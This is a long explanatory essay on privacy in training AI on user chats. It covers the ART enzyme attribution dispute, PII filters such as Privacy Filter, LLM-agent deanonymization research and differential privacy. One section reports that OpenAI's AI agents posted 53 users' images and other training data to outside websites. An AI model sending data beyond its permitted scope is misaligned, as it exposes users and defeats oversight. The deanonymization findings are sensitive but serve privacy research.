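On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In some viruses that infect bacteria, they found one of these enzymes beside a partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic named the system ART, and nobody yet knows what it does.

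Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting, the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. It had published none of this, but it regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre said he was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models".

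He made a narrower claim to CNN in October. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes him as saying "It is essentially the same finding", and reports that he had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. But he did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and said he couldn't demonstrate that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implied. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that he has nevertheless decided to stop using Claude.

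According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that the company's molecular biology team has no access to such transcripts.

The statement about published work doesn't contradict Mestre, who says his was unpublished. In the statement about access, Anthropic denies that its biologists read his chats, which is a separate question from whether a model was trained on them. Anthropic can't have meant the statement about training to cover every Claude model, because it tells consumers that it will use their chats to improve its models if they allow it, and its public summary for Claude Opus 5 lists user chats among the training data. It probably meant the model that ran the search, which seems to have been Mythos 5, but the quoted words don't name a model.

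"Transcripts" is also ambiguous. A developer could train on a reviewer's rewritten answer, a summary of a chat, or artificial examples based on one, and truthfully say that it hadn't trained on the transcript. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. But rewriting is much more likely to preserve an idea than a phone number, so a complete denial would need to cover such material.

### Other ways to reach the same finding

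Both sides could be telling the truth. The DNA was in databases that Claude could search, and anyone who looked at the right stretch could see the repeats. In Anthropic's technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say that the session transcripts show Claude recognizing the repeats directly in the sequence. They link this to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. Recul reports that one agent called the DNA "spectacular" and said it could see the repeats "by eye".

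This is decent evidence that Claude didn't need Mestre's chats to notice the pattern, but weaker evidence that the chats had no influence. Earlier training could have made an agent more inclined to look there or to judge the result important. The account also comes entirely from Anthropic.

Human direction may explain part of the match, as Mestre suggested. Anthropic says its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had "mostly, though not entirely" found the system. Bot Mutiny points out that, according to the technical report, the agents ran the search without intervention, and then "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The biologist Ilya Finkelstein noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Choosing reverse transcriptases at the outset had narrowed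 the search to Mestre's specialty.

The idea was also less secret than the dispute might suggest. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, though Anthropic says Claude was the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems". Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a somewhat similar system. Claude or Anthropic's biologists could have got useful hints from published work on related systems.

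The base-rate problem also applies here. Many scientists use Claude, so when it finds something, there is a fair chance that one of them was already working on it and had told Claude. The agents also surveyed more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases. A thorough survey of that size would probably find systems that specialists already knew about, whether or not Claude had been trained on their chats.

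### How to trace an idea

Membership inference can't settle this. It could at best show that Mythos 5 had trained on one of Mestre's drafts, and not that the draft led to the discovery. The question is counterfactual, like the memorization scores described earlier:

$$\Pr(\text{finds ART} \mid \text{trained with the chats}) - \Pr(\text{finds ART} \mid \text{trained without them})$$

If Anthropic never trained the model on the chats or on anything derived from them, the chats can't have influenced it through training. The quickest check is to search the training data for the team's conversations, gene identifiers and distinctive phrases, including in summaries and rewritten replies. Only Anthropic can run this search, though it could let an independent auditor do so. The dates and account settings might be enough to rule out training on the chats. They would be if the chats took place after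 Anthropic had finished collecting training data, or if the account didn't allow training and Anthropic respected that setting.

If the chats were found in the training data, Anthropic would have to try to repeat the discovery with a model that hadn't been trained on them. Retraining Mythos 5 from scratch would be extremely expensive, but if the chats had entered only during post-training, the company could take a version saved before that stage and redo post-training without them. It would then run the search many times with each model. If both found ART in six searches out of ten, the chats probably made little difference. If only the original model found it, Mestre's concern would look justified. Using an older Claude model as the control would be cheaper but less informative, because it might fail only because it is worse at biology.

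Outsiders could look for accidental canaries, which are mistakes or arbitrary choices in a person's chats that a model later repeats. These are much better evidence of copying than a true fact about DNA, which anyone can discover independently. If Mestre's drafts put a boundary in the wrong place or grouped the enzymes in an odd way, and Claude did the same before seeing the sequences, coincidence would be hard to believe. The nickname "Jumbotron" is weaker evidence. It looks like a pun on jumbo phages, the very large viruses where the team found the enzymes, and retrons, a known family of reverse transcriptase systems, so a model might produce it independently. Newspapers have also printed the nickname, which rules out the test for any model trained on later web text.

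Even this would not show whether people steered the search. To find out, an auditor would need the initial prompt, any earlier trial runs, and the full records of the 949 agent sessions, to see why the agents chose 20 of the 3,500 candidate systems for written reports. Mestre's team would also have to provide dated drafts, because no outsider has yet been able to check how closely the two findings match.

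## Does removing names make chat logs safe to train on?

Before training on conversations, developers try to clean them, mostly through de-identification, which removes names, contact details, account numbers and similar identifiers. How much this protects users depends on what they type and how much of it a filter can detect.

### What people type

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its makers gave people free access to the models in return for permission to publish their chats. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector from Microsoft on a sample of the English conversations. It found personally identifiable information in more than 70% of users' queries, even though WildChat's makers had already used another tool to remove it.

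The 70% figure overstates the problem because it includes the names of organizations and of characters in stories that users had requested. Some of the rarer finds were more serious. The researchers checked the email and street addresses and found that almost all were genuine and many belonged to real people. Every string that the detector labelled as an international bank account number was something else, usually an access token, which works like a password for an online service. Users often disclosed PII while asking for help with unrelated tasks, including in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests.

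Almost 15% of the WildChat queries mentioned a sensitive topic that PII detectors don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences. This rate may be higher than on ordinary ChatGPT, since some people may have used WildChat to keep such requests off their own accounts. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that WildChat's makers removed more data after researchers told them what the first cleaning had missed.

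Complete account histories give a better picture of ordinary use. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label 1.24 million messages, and it flagged 34.5% as containing personal information. Of those flagged messages, 25% were about work or education, 19% about habits and 12% about mood or personality. Only 2.0% fell under personal identifiers and 1.9% under account credentials, the main targets of de-identification. Some of the 11% about location presumably contained addresses, which de-identification also targets.

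In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found personal health information in 21% of 179,057 conversations from the same donors. They rated the privacy risk as high or extreme in 3.6%, citing stigmatized conditions, direct identifiers and precise locations. An automated tool had already replaced names, places and phone numbers with placeholders, so if their labels are correct, the tool missed some identifiers.

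Conversations about mental health reveal even more. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a single conversation exposed 33% of a user's personal profile on average, or 41% under a looser definition. All but one of the conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about the user's mental health.

### How a filter finds a name

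Older tools look for fixed patterns, such as a run of digits near the word "phone". Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a small language model that also takes the surrounding words into account. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version of it internally.

If a user types "I'm Nadia Rahman, call me on 555 0142", the filter estimates the probability of 33 possible labels for each token. One label means ordinary text. The other 32 combine eight categories with four positions, because a token can begin, continue, or end an identifier, or be the whole of it. "Nadia" would probably score highest as the beginning of a name and "Rahman" as the end. The filter then chooses the most probable consistent sequence of labels, so a name can't end before it begins. The software replaces the identifiers it has labelled with placeholders, which leaves "I'm [name], call me on [phone number]".

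The eight categories are names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The filter is supposed to leave public information alone and mask only what relates to a private person.

Privacy Filter would probably leave Nadia's conversation about her palpitations unchanged. She never typed her name or phone number, and none of its categories covers the sertraline, the secret she is keeping from her husband, or her mother's death at 49. OpenAI warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool" and recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text.

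### What 98% recall leaves behind

On a benchmark called PII-Masking-300k, Privacy Filter finds 98% of identifiers (its recall), and 94% of what it masks is an identifier (its precision). At these rates, filtering a training set with a million identifiers would miss 20,000 of them and mask about 62,000 pieces of harmless text.

According to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), the filter's 98% recall counts tokens rather than whole identifiers. The share of identifiers left partly readable could therefore be higher than 2%. If the filter masks nine of the ten tokens in an address, its recall for that address is 90%, even if the remaining token is the house number.

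The benchmark's text is also synthetic and much tidier than real chats. *REDACT* (2026) notes that AI4Privacy, which publishes the benchmark, generates text from templates, which limits its variety. When de Bourcy and colleagues tried the filter on synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, recall fell to 79.5%. At that rate, the filter would miss about 205,000 of every million identifiers. They attribute part of the drop to unusual kinds of account numbers in that dataset.

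They also tested how much the filter relies on clues such as "my home landline number is". These are the recall rates for short English examples with the clue before the identifier, after it, or missing:

| Identifier | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Person's name | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Password or other secret | 71% | 42% | 36% |
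| Address | 41% | 37% | 21% |

A filter can recognize an email address anywhere, but it can miss a phone number that appears without context, because the number looks like any other string of digits. People often send bare numbers in chats, for instance when an assistant drafting a letter asks for their phone number. A developer could avoid some of these misses by filtering whole conversations instead of single messages. The low detection rates for postal addresses are more worrying, since context doesn't improve them much.

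Unusual formatting causes further misses. Recall was 67% for numbers spelled out as words and 63% for identifiers with odd spacing. The filter also performed poorly when a user said that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later. Its recall on synthetic text in other languages ranged from 93% for Portuguese to 80% for Hausa.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the released version on 32 benchmarks without fine-tuning. Recall was 85% on another AI4Privacy dataset, 82% on medical text and 49% on English financial documents. In the financial documents, the filter found formatted account numbers but missed details in running text, such as a person's employer. These tests counted an identifier only if the filter marked exactly the right characters, which is stricter than counting tokens.

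Uppala's report that performance "collapses" for Arabic and Cyrillic scripts is probably too pessimistic. The tests used Persian and Ukrainian text from a general benchmark for finding names in news and encyclopedia-style writing. The filter deliberately leaves public figures' names in place, so it should do badly on such text, and it scored poorly even in English. In de Bourcy and colleagues' own tests with personal data, recall was 86% for Arabic and 89% for Russian.

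Recall also depends on what counts as an identifier. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) had a language model relabel two benchmarks using detailed written definitions. For five types of identifier in an AI4Privacy benchmark, including passport and credit card numbers, the model rejected 59–86% of the examples that either the old or the new labels marked as positive. One rejected example was an instruction to bring "your YV9022888", with nothing to suggest that this was a passport. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disagreements and agreed with the new labels in about 70% of cases. A filter can therefore lose points for ignoring a meaningless string, or gain them by learning a benchmark's labeling quirks.

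Most chats contain no passport numbers, so a filter that flags too much will mostly damage harmless text. Hsu and Berlin therefore used 100,000 WildChat conversations to set each detector's threshold so that false alarms were rare, but a stricter threshold makes a filter miss more identifiers. None of these tests measured recall on ChatGPT's training data, so the 20,000 figure is best read as an illustration, and probably an optimistic one.

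### A story without a name

Even a perfect filter wouldn't make every conversation anonymous. Suppose a man asks an assistant for help with a letter to his accountant. He says he is the only vet on an island of 900 people, that he took over the practice after his father's stroke last spring, and that he has gambled away the money he owed in tax. He gives no name, address or number, so a filter has nothing to remove. Anyone on the island who read the conversation would know who he was, and a stranger could probably find him by looking up vets on small islands.

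Most people's circumstances are less distinctive, but a few ordinary facts together can still identify someone. If three unrelated facts apply to one person in 50, one in 100, and one in 200, respectively, all three apply to only one person in a million.

Identifying someone from anonymous writing used to take a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated the work with AI agents for $1 to $4 per person. A language model summarizes what someone has written, including details it has to infer. An agent then searches the web for people who fit the summary and checks the candidates against it.

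Researchers tested whether an AI agent could identify people from redacted interviews. An Anthropic system had interviewed 125 scientists about AI, and Anthropic published the interviews after redacting parts of them. The researchers picked 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they can't be sure of the exact number because they had no answer key. Scientists are also unusually easy to identify because they publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names.

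The researchers knew the identities of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, because those users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each person's posts. It correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. These people had made no effort to hide, and the agent could draw on everything they had posted, so the success rate for a single chat would surely be lower. In a harder test, a related method tried to match Reddit users' accounts across different film communities. It found only 2.8% of the pairs when the researchers required 99% of its matches to be right.

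It is easier to identify someone in scrubbed data if you already know a few facts about them. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who has a scrubbed dataset and knows three things about someone in it. The attacker finds the record that best matches those facts, then reads the rest. After Microsoft's commercial PII remover had cleaned a set of medical notes, 74% of the original information could still be inferred. That figure is not the share of patients the attacker identified. The notes came from medical exam questions, and most of the surviving information was presumably about symptoms, which the tool was never meant to remove. The score also gives credit for facts that happen to match in the wrong patient's record. Still, the attack closely resembles what Nadia's sister-in-law could do if she got the logs and already knew about the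 palpitations and how Nadia's mother had died.

### What a model can guess about the writer

A reader can also learn things about a user without finding out who they are. Zaman and Garimella tested this on 1,057 of their donors. They first removed every message in which a user explicitly stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3 70B to guess some of these facts from what remained. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 if every answer is right:

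| Attribute | Llama's guesses | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the model correctly identified a user's country or gender, it usually needed only the first 5% of their history. The country result is less impressive than it looks, because anyone in this group who writes in Portuguese is almost certainly Brazilian.

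The errors were systematic. The model mistook half the women for men, often because they had asked technical questions. It misjudged the country of about half the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerians, often because it treated their fluent English or technical skill as a sign that they were American or British. It put no user over 45 in the right age bracket. Removing explicit statements therefore leaves people who fit the model's stereotypes exposed and leads to false profiles of people who don't.

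Both kinds of attack require the text of the chats, which an attacker could get from a leak of the training set or by extracting it from the trained model. If someone extracted Nadia's chat, the filter would do little to stop her husband from recognizing her.

### The original is still in the log

De-identification before training normally cleans a copy. The original remains in the developer's records until the developer deletes it.

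Google's reviewers and authorized OpenAI staff can read some of these records. Filtering can require more readers, because somebody has to look at sensitive text to check whether the filter worked. For example, a reviewer might read about Nadia's pills to make sure nobody else could connect them to her.

The assistant may also keep its own notes. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of the entries in its memory without an explicit request from the user. Some entries made a passing symptom look like a lasting diagnosis, which would be more damaging in a breach than the original remark.

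Stored prompts do leak. Tom's Guide's *AI image generator’s data leak exposed thousands of prompts* describes such a case at GenNomis, an image-generation service.

### The 53 images

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a leak that started with data collected for training. Its AI agents had sent material from the company's internal training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* that OpenAI found 53 instances in which images that users had put into ChatGPT ended up on image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, so people couldn't find them by browsing, but anyone who has an unlisted link can usually open it.

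The images came from users who had not opted out of training. OpenAI excludes data from business accounts by default. By late September, it had worked with the hosting companies to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest.

The user images that OpenAI's agents leaked had already been de-identified. OpenAI removes account details before training, then uses a version of Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026). The company said that it couldn't link the images back to accounts and that this was "not an appropriate use of this data". Three people familiar with its practices told Reuters that anonymized data may still contain personal details.

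Removing names probably doesn't make images safe to train on. The released Privacy Filter works on text, and removing a name from a caption doesn't hide a face, a child's school uniform or the view from a window. OpenAI did not say whether the images showed real people. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether 53 was the number of images or of users, who might each have uploaded several.

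If de-identification really prevents OpenAI from connecting an image to an account, the company presumably can't notify the affected users. Yet someone who found one of the pictures might still recognize the person in it.

The incident shows that opting in or out can determine whether a user's data is exposed, even if no model memorizes it. Data from users who had opted out shouldn't have been in the training set, so the agents shouldn't have been able to post it. Fifty-three cases is a tiny number for a service with more than a billion users.

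### What filtering achieves

Filtering works best on the details that are most dangerous for a model to repeat, such as passwords, phone numbers and account numbers. A thief could use them, and removing them makes the model almost no worse. Even a filter that removes only four-fifths of them helps, partly because it leaves fewer repeated copies for the model to memorize.

Removing names also makes memorized details harder to extract. In OpenAI's canary experiments, the model learned to associate a customer's name with a reference number. If the name never reaches the training data, the model can't learn that association, so prompting it with "Nadia Rahman" won't help an attacker retrieve her number. The attacker would have to know enough of her story to prompt the model with that instead. But the filter has to catch a detail in the reply as well as in the user's message, or it can make memorization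 worse.

Developers can also improve greatly on the released filter's weakest results by fine-tuning it. When de Bourcy and colleagues fine-tuned it on a tenth of the training examples from the medical and legal dataset, recall rose from 79.5% to 96%. The test examples closely resembled the training ones, so the improvement on varied chats would probably be smaller. Developers could also use a large general model. In Uppala's medical test, GPT-4o, now a fairly old model, found 95% of the identifiers, while Privacy Filter found 82%. Running a large model on every conversation would be expensive, so Hsu and Berlin suggest scanning everything with a very small detector and sending only the suspicious text to a slower one.

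Better detection won't solve the problem for the vet or Nadia. To make Nadia's chat anonymous, a developer would have to remove or alter the antidepressant, the timing and the family history. Those facts made the second reply better than the first, and without them a model would learn very little from the conversation about when palpitations need attention. A filter also requires someone to decide in advance which details are identifying, whereas differential privacy limits the influence of a whole conversation on the model, whatever it contains.

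## What does differential privacy guarantee, and at what cost?

Suppose a developer trains one assistant on a set of chats that includes Nadia's and another on the same set without hers. If nobody can tell which assistant is which, nobody can learn much about her from the first one. Differential privacy (DP) turns this idea into a mathematical requirement on the training method.

Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. A training method $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for any two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set $S$ of possible models,

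$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Neighbouring datasets are identical except that one lacks a single unit of data, such as Nadia's chat. $S$ could be the set of all models that would complete "my door code is" with her code. If training without her chat has a 1% chance of producing such a model, then training with it has a chance of at most $1\% \times e^{\varepsilon} + \delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ therefore means stronger privacy.

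$\delta$ is an allowance for failure, and it has to be tiny. A method that picked one of $n$ chats at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$. Researchers therefore usually make $\delta$ much smaller than $1/n$, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

The guarantee also holds whatever people later do to the model without going back to the data, a property called post-processing, which no filter has. It covers publishing the weights, prompting the model a million times, fine-tuning it to recover memorized text, and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

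Differential privacy doesn't hide general facts. If thousands of users report palpitations after starting sertraline, the model can learn the link whether or not Nadia's chat is in the training data. Someone who knows she takes the drug can then infer that she may have palpitations too.

### How much an attacker can learn

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let $S$ be all the models for which an attacker's test answers "Nadia's chat was in the training data". If the chat was there, the probability of landing in $S$ is the test's true-positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

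$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 2$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4, so any test with a 1% false-positive rate can detect at most about 7.4% of the training chats, plus $\delta$.

The same argument limits how well an attacker can guess a secret. Without Nadia's chat, an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing her six-digit door code, assuming nobody else typed it. With the chat, the chance is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ in a million, plus $\delta$. Leaving out $\delta$, the limits are:

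| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest chance of guessing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 0.00016% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.0007% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% | 0.005% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit | 0.3% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 8 therefore gives only a weak formal guarantee of hiding whether a chat was in the data, but it still protects a random code well. It gives much less protection to a fact that an attacker already has a good chance of guessing, such as which common antidepressant someone takes.

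These are worst-case limits, and real attacks may be much less successful than they allow. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, note that an $\varepsilon$ of 1,000 provides no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, but that earlier studies found even larger values effective against attacks that reconstruct training data. A large $\varepsilon$ can be useful in practice, but the developer is then relying on experiments again instead of a proof.

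### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, which is a list of small changes to the weights that would reduce the loss. The usual private version, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), changes this in two ways. It limits the size of each example's gradient, then adds random noise to the total:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

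$B$ is the batch size, $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$, and $\lVert g_i \rVert$ is its length. $C$ is the clipping limit. $\mathcal{N}$ is bell-curve noise, drawn separately for every weight, and $\sigma$ sets its amount.

Suppose $C$ is 1 and Nadia's chat is so unusual that its gradient has a length of 5. Clipping divides the gradient by 5, so her chat can move the total by at most 1, the same as anyone else's. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether a contribution of that size was there. A pattern that appears in thousands of chats still stands out from the noise because the contributions add up.

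Each training step adds to the privacy loss, so the developer tracks the total with a program called a privacy accountant. Because batches are chosen at random, any one chat is in only some of them, and an attacker doesn't know which. Each step therefore reveals less than it would if every batch included the chat. The developer normally chooses $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the number of steps in advance, and the accountant calculates how much noise they require.

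Privacy losses also add up across models, a property called composition. If a developer keeps Nadia's chat for five years and trains five generations of assistants on it, each with $\varepsilon = 2$, the simplest calculation gives a total of 10. The developer could accurately announce that each model has an $\varepsilon$ of 2, but that would understate what someone with access to all five could learn.

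### One chat or everything a person wrote

Everything above depends on the privacy unit, which is what the developer removes from one dataset to get its neighbour. If the unit is one conversation, the guarantee compares a model trained on all of Nadia's chats with one trained on all but one of them. If she mentions her address in fifty chats, this guarantee does little to protect it.

The general rule for a person with $k$ conversations multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $k$. Under a strict-looking $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 per conversation, someone with 500 conversations has an $\varepsilon$ of 250. Since $e^{250}$ is about 1 followed by 108 zeros, the limit on any attack's success rate is far above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The rule also multiplies $\delta$ by roughly $e^{250}$. The people who use an assistant most, and probably confide in it most, get the weakest guarantee.

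Published work often protects units even smaller than a conversation. Google trained VaultGemma, an open one-billion-parameter model, with $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) explains that one document could be split across several sequences and could enter the training mixture up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate unit.

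User-level DP protects everything one person contributed as a single unit. Chua and colleagues compared two ways to achieve it. In group privacy, the developer keeps at most $k$ records per person and runs ordinary DP-SGD with enough extra noise to hide all $k$. In user-wise DP-SGD, each batch is a random set of people. For each person, the developer averages the gradients from several of their records and clips the average, so someone with 5,000 records can't move the model further than someone with one.

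They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on about 240,000 Enron emails, treating each sender as a unit, and measured perplexity on other emails. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. User-wise DP-SGD reached 28.3 with $\varepsilon = 8$ and 33.4 with $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with 18.6 without noise. Group privacy was slightly worse at both settings. The choice of method therefore affected perplexity far less than adding user-level privacy at all, at least with this small dataset.

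Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, worked with models of up to hundreds of millions of parameters and hundreds of thousands of users. They improved the accounting for group privacy, so the same guarantee requires much less noise. For a fixed $\delta$, the privacy loss under the old general conversion grew exponentially with the number of examples per person, whereas their bound for DP-SGD grows almost linearly.

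Developers still have to cap each person's contribution, and a low cap discards data. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, a later account of the work, Ganesh and Charles (2025) recommend the median number of examples per person as the cap for group privacy. They also report that both methods of private fine-tuning improved on the starting model. The better method under strict privacy is less clear. The 2024 paper says sampling whole users is significantly better in that case, while the later account describes strict privacy as an exception on a dataset of news articles.

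Differential privacy (DP) is easier to apply when there are many users, because each person's data has less effect on the total. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* warns that user-level DP can greatly reduce performance when there are few users, and describes even 3,000 as rather small. The largest assistants have hundreds of millions of users, so their developers are unusually well placed to use user-level DP.

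### Private post-training

DP-SGD works with any loss that can be computed one example at a time, so a developer can use it for SFT with little change. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, uses it to fine-tune a code-completion model on private code. DP-SGD should also work for direct preference learning, because each preference pair has its own gradient.

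RL is more complicated because user data can enter at several points. In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) made all three stages of the classic method private by using DP-SGD for SFT, the reward model and the RL updates.

The reward model also needs to be trained privately, even though the assistant isn't trained directly on the reward model's data. Its scores affect every RL update, so if it isn't private, every update depends on the preferences of everyone in its training data. That invalidates the privacy calculation for random batches, which assumes that a person's data affects only the batches that contain it. If the reward model is already private, the post-processing property lets the developer use it as freely as a public one.

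Wu and colleagues first trained GPT-2 models to write positive film reviews, using a public model to score the reviews. The largest GPT-2 they tested scored −0.24 before training, 3.20 after private training with $\varepsilon = 4$, and 3.32 after ordinary training. Summarizing Reddit posts was harder, and for this task they had to train the reward model on human preferences. The largest model's score rose from −0.06 to 1.06 with $\varepsilon = 4$, and to 1.49 without DP. The medium-sized model scored only about half as high with private training as with ordinary training.

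Their accounting assumes that each person's data enters only one stage. In a real pipeline, Nadia's chat could supply an SFT example, a preference pair and an RL prompt. An $\varepsilon$ of 4 would then become 12 by simple addition, unless the developer kept the stages' data separate or divided the privacy budget between them. The models are also old and small. Research has continued, for example in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025).

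A developer could protect only the preference labels, which record which reply a user preferred. The simplest method is randomized response, which randomly flips some labels before training. If the probability of a flip is $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, a label is $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to be kept as flipped. For $\varepsilon = 2$, the method flips about 12% of labels. The developer knows the flip rate and can correct for it on average, but would need roughly 1.7 times as many labels to estimate a preference as precisely as without flipping. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it would need about 17 times as many.

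This involves only a small tradeoff, but it protects the wrong thing in Nadia's case. She could deny having disliked the coffee advice, but her message about the sertraline would go into training without protection. Label privacy makes more sense when the prompts are public and the choices are sensitive, as when people compare answers to political questions.

### Synthetic prompts

The most promising results for chat data come from training the assistant on artificial prompts instead of real chats. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) used differential privacy to generate prompts that resemble what people ask, starting with 180,000 real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

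They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters on these prompts, using a variant of DP-SGD, and had it write a million new ones. The artificial prompts didn't match the mix of real requests very well, so the researchers sorted them into 1,000 groups by meaning and counted how many real prompts most resembled each group. They added noise to the counts, then drew artificial prompts from each group in proportion to its noisy count. If many people had asked for help with Python, for example, the researchers would keep more of the artificial prompts about Python. This step weakened the privacy guarantee only slightly, raising $\varepsilon$ from 5.94 to 5.98.

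GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote replies to the selected prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA model on the results. GPT-4 then compared its answers with those of a baseline model trained on standard academic tasks:

| Training data for the 7-billion-parameter model | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Real prompts, no DP | 68.9% |
| Artificial prompts, $\varepsilon = 5.98$ | 67.8% |
| Artificial prompts, $\varepsilon = 2.91$ | 65.6% |
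| Real prompts and replies, trained with DP, $\varepsilon = 5.94$ | 60.7% |

Training on artificial prompts lowered performance by only about one percentage point, while private training on the real prompts and their replies lowered it by eight. Yu and colleagues suspect the difference is because replies are much longer than prompts, so there is more text to protect. Replies to artificial prompts never contain private data, so the model can be trained on them as normal. The artificial prompts also did about as well as real ones in a smaller reinforcement learning experiment.

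Unlike private training, the method also lets reviewers read and label the artificial prompts without seeing anyone's real chat, so the people who write model answers would not see Nadia's message.

Canary tests suggest that generators trained with differential privacy (DP) avoid leaking secrets from their training data. The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with GPT-2 and Yelp reviews in which a generator trained without DP reproduced planted canaries 80% of the time. The survey counts the version trained with DP as a success.

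But Yu and colleagues used a single prompt as the privacy unit. An $\varepsilon$ of 5.98 is loose even for one prompt, and for a person with 500 prompts the general bound gives no useful guarantee. A developer would need to combine the method with user-level DP, which these experiments didn't test. The artificial prompts also leave out users' reactions, so a developer couldn't learn from them that Nadia disliked the coffee advice. DP also makes the generator unlikely to reproduce a rare combination of circumstances like hers, even with the identifying details changed.

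### What it costs in quality

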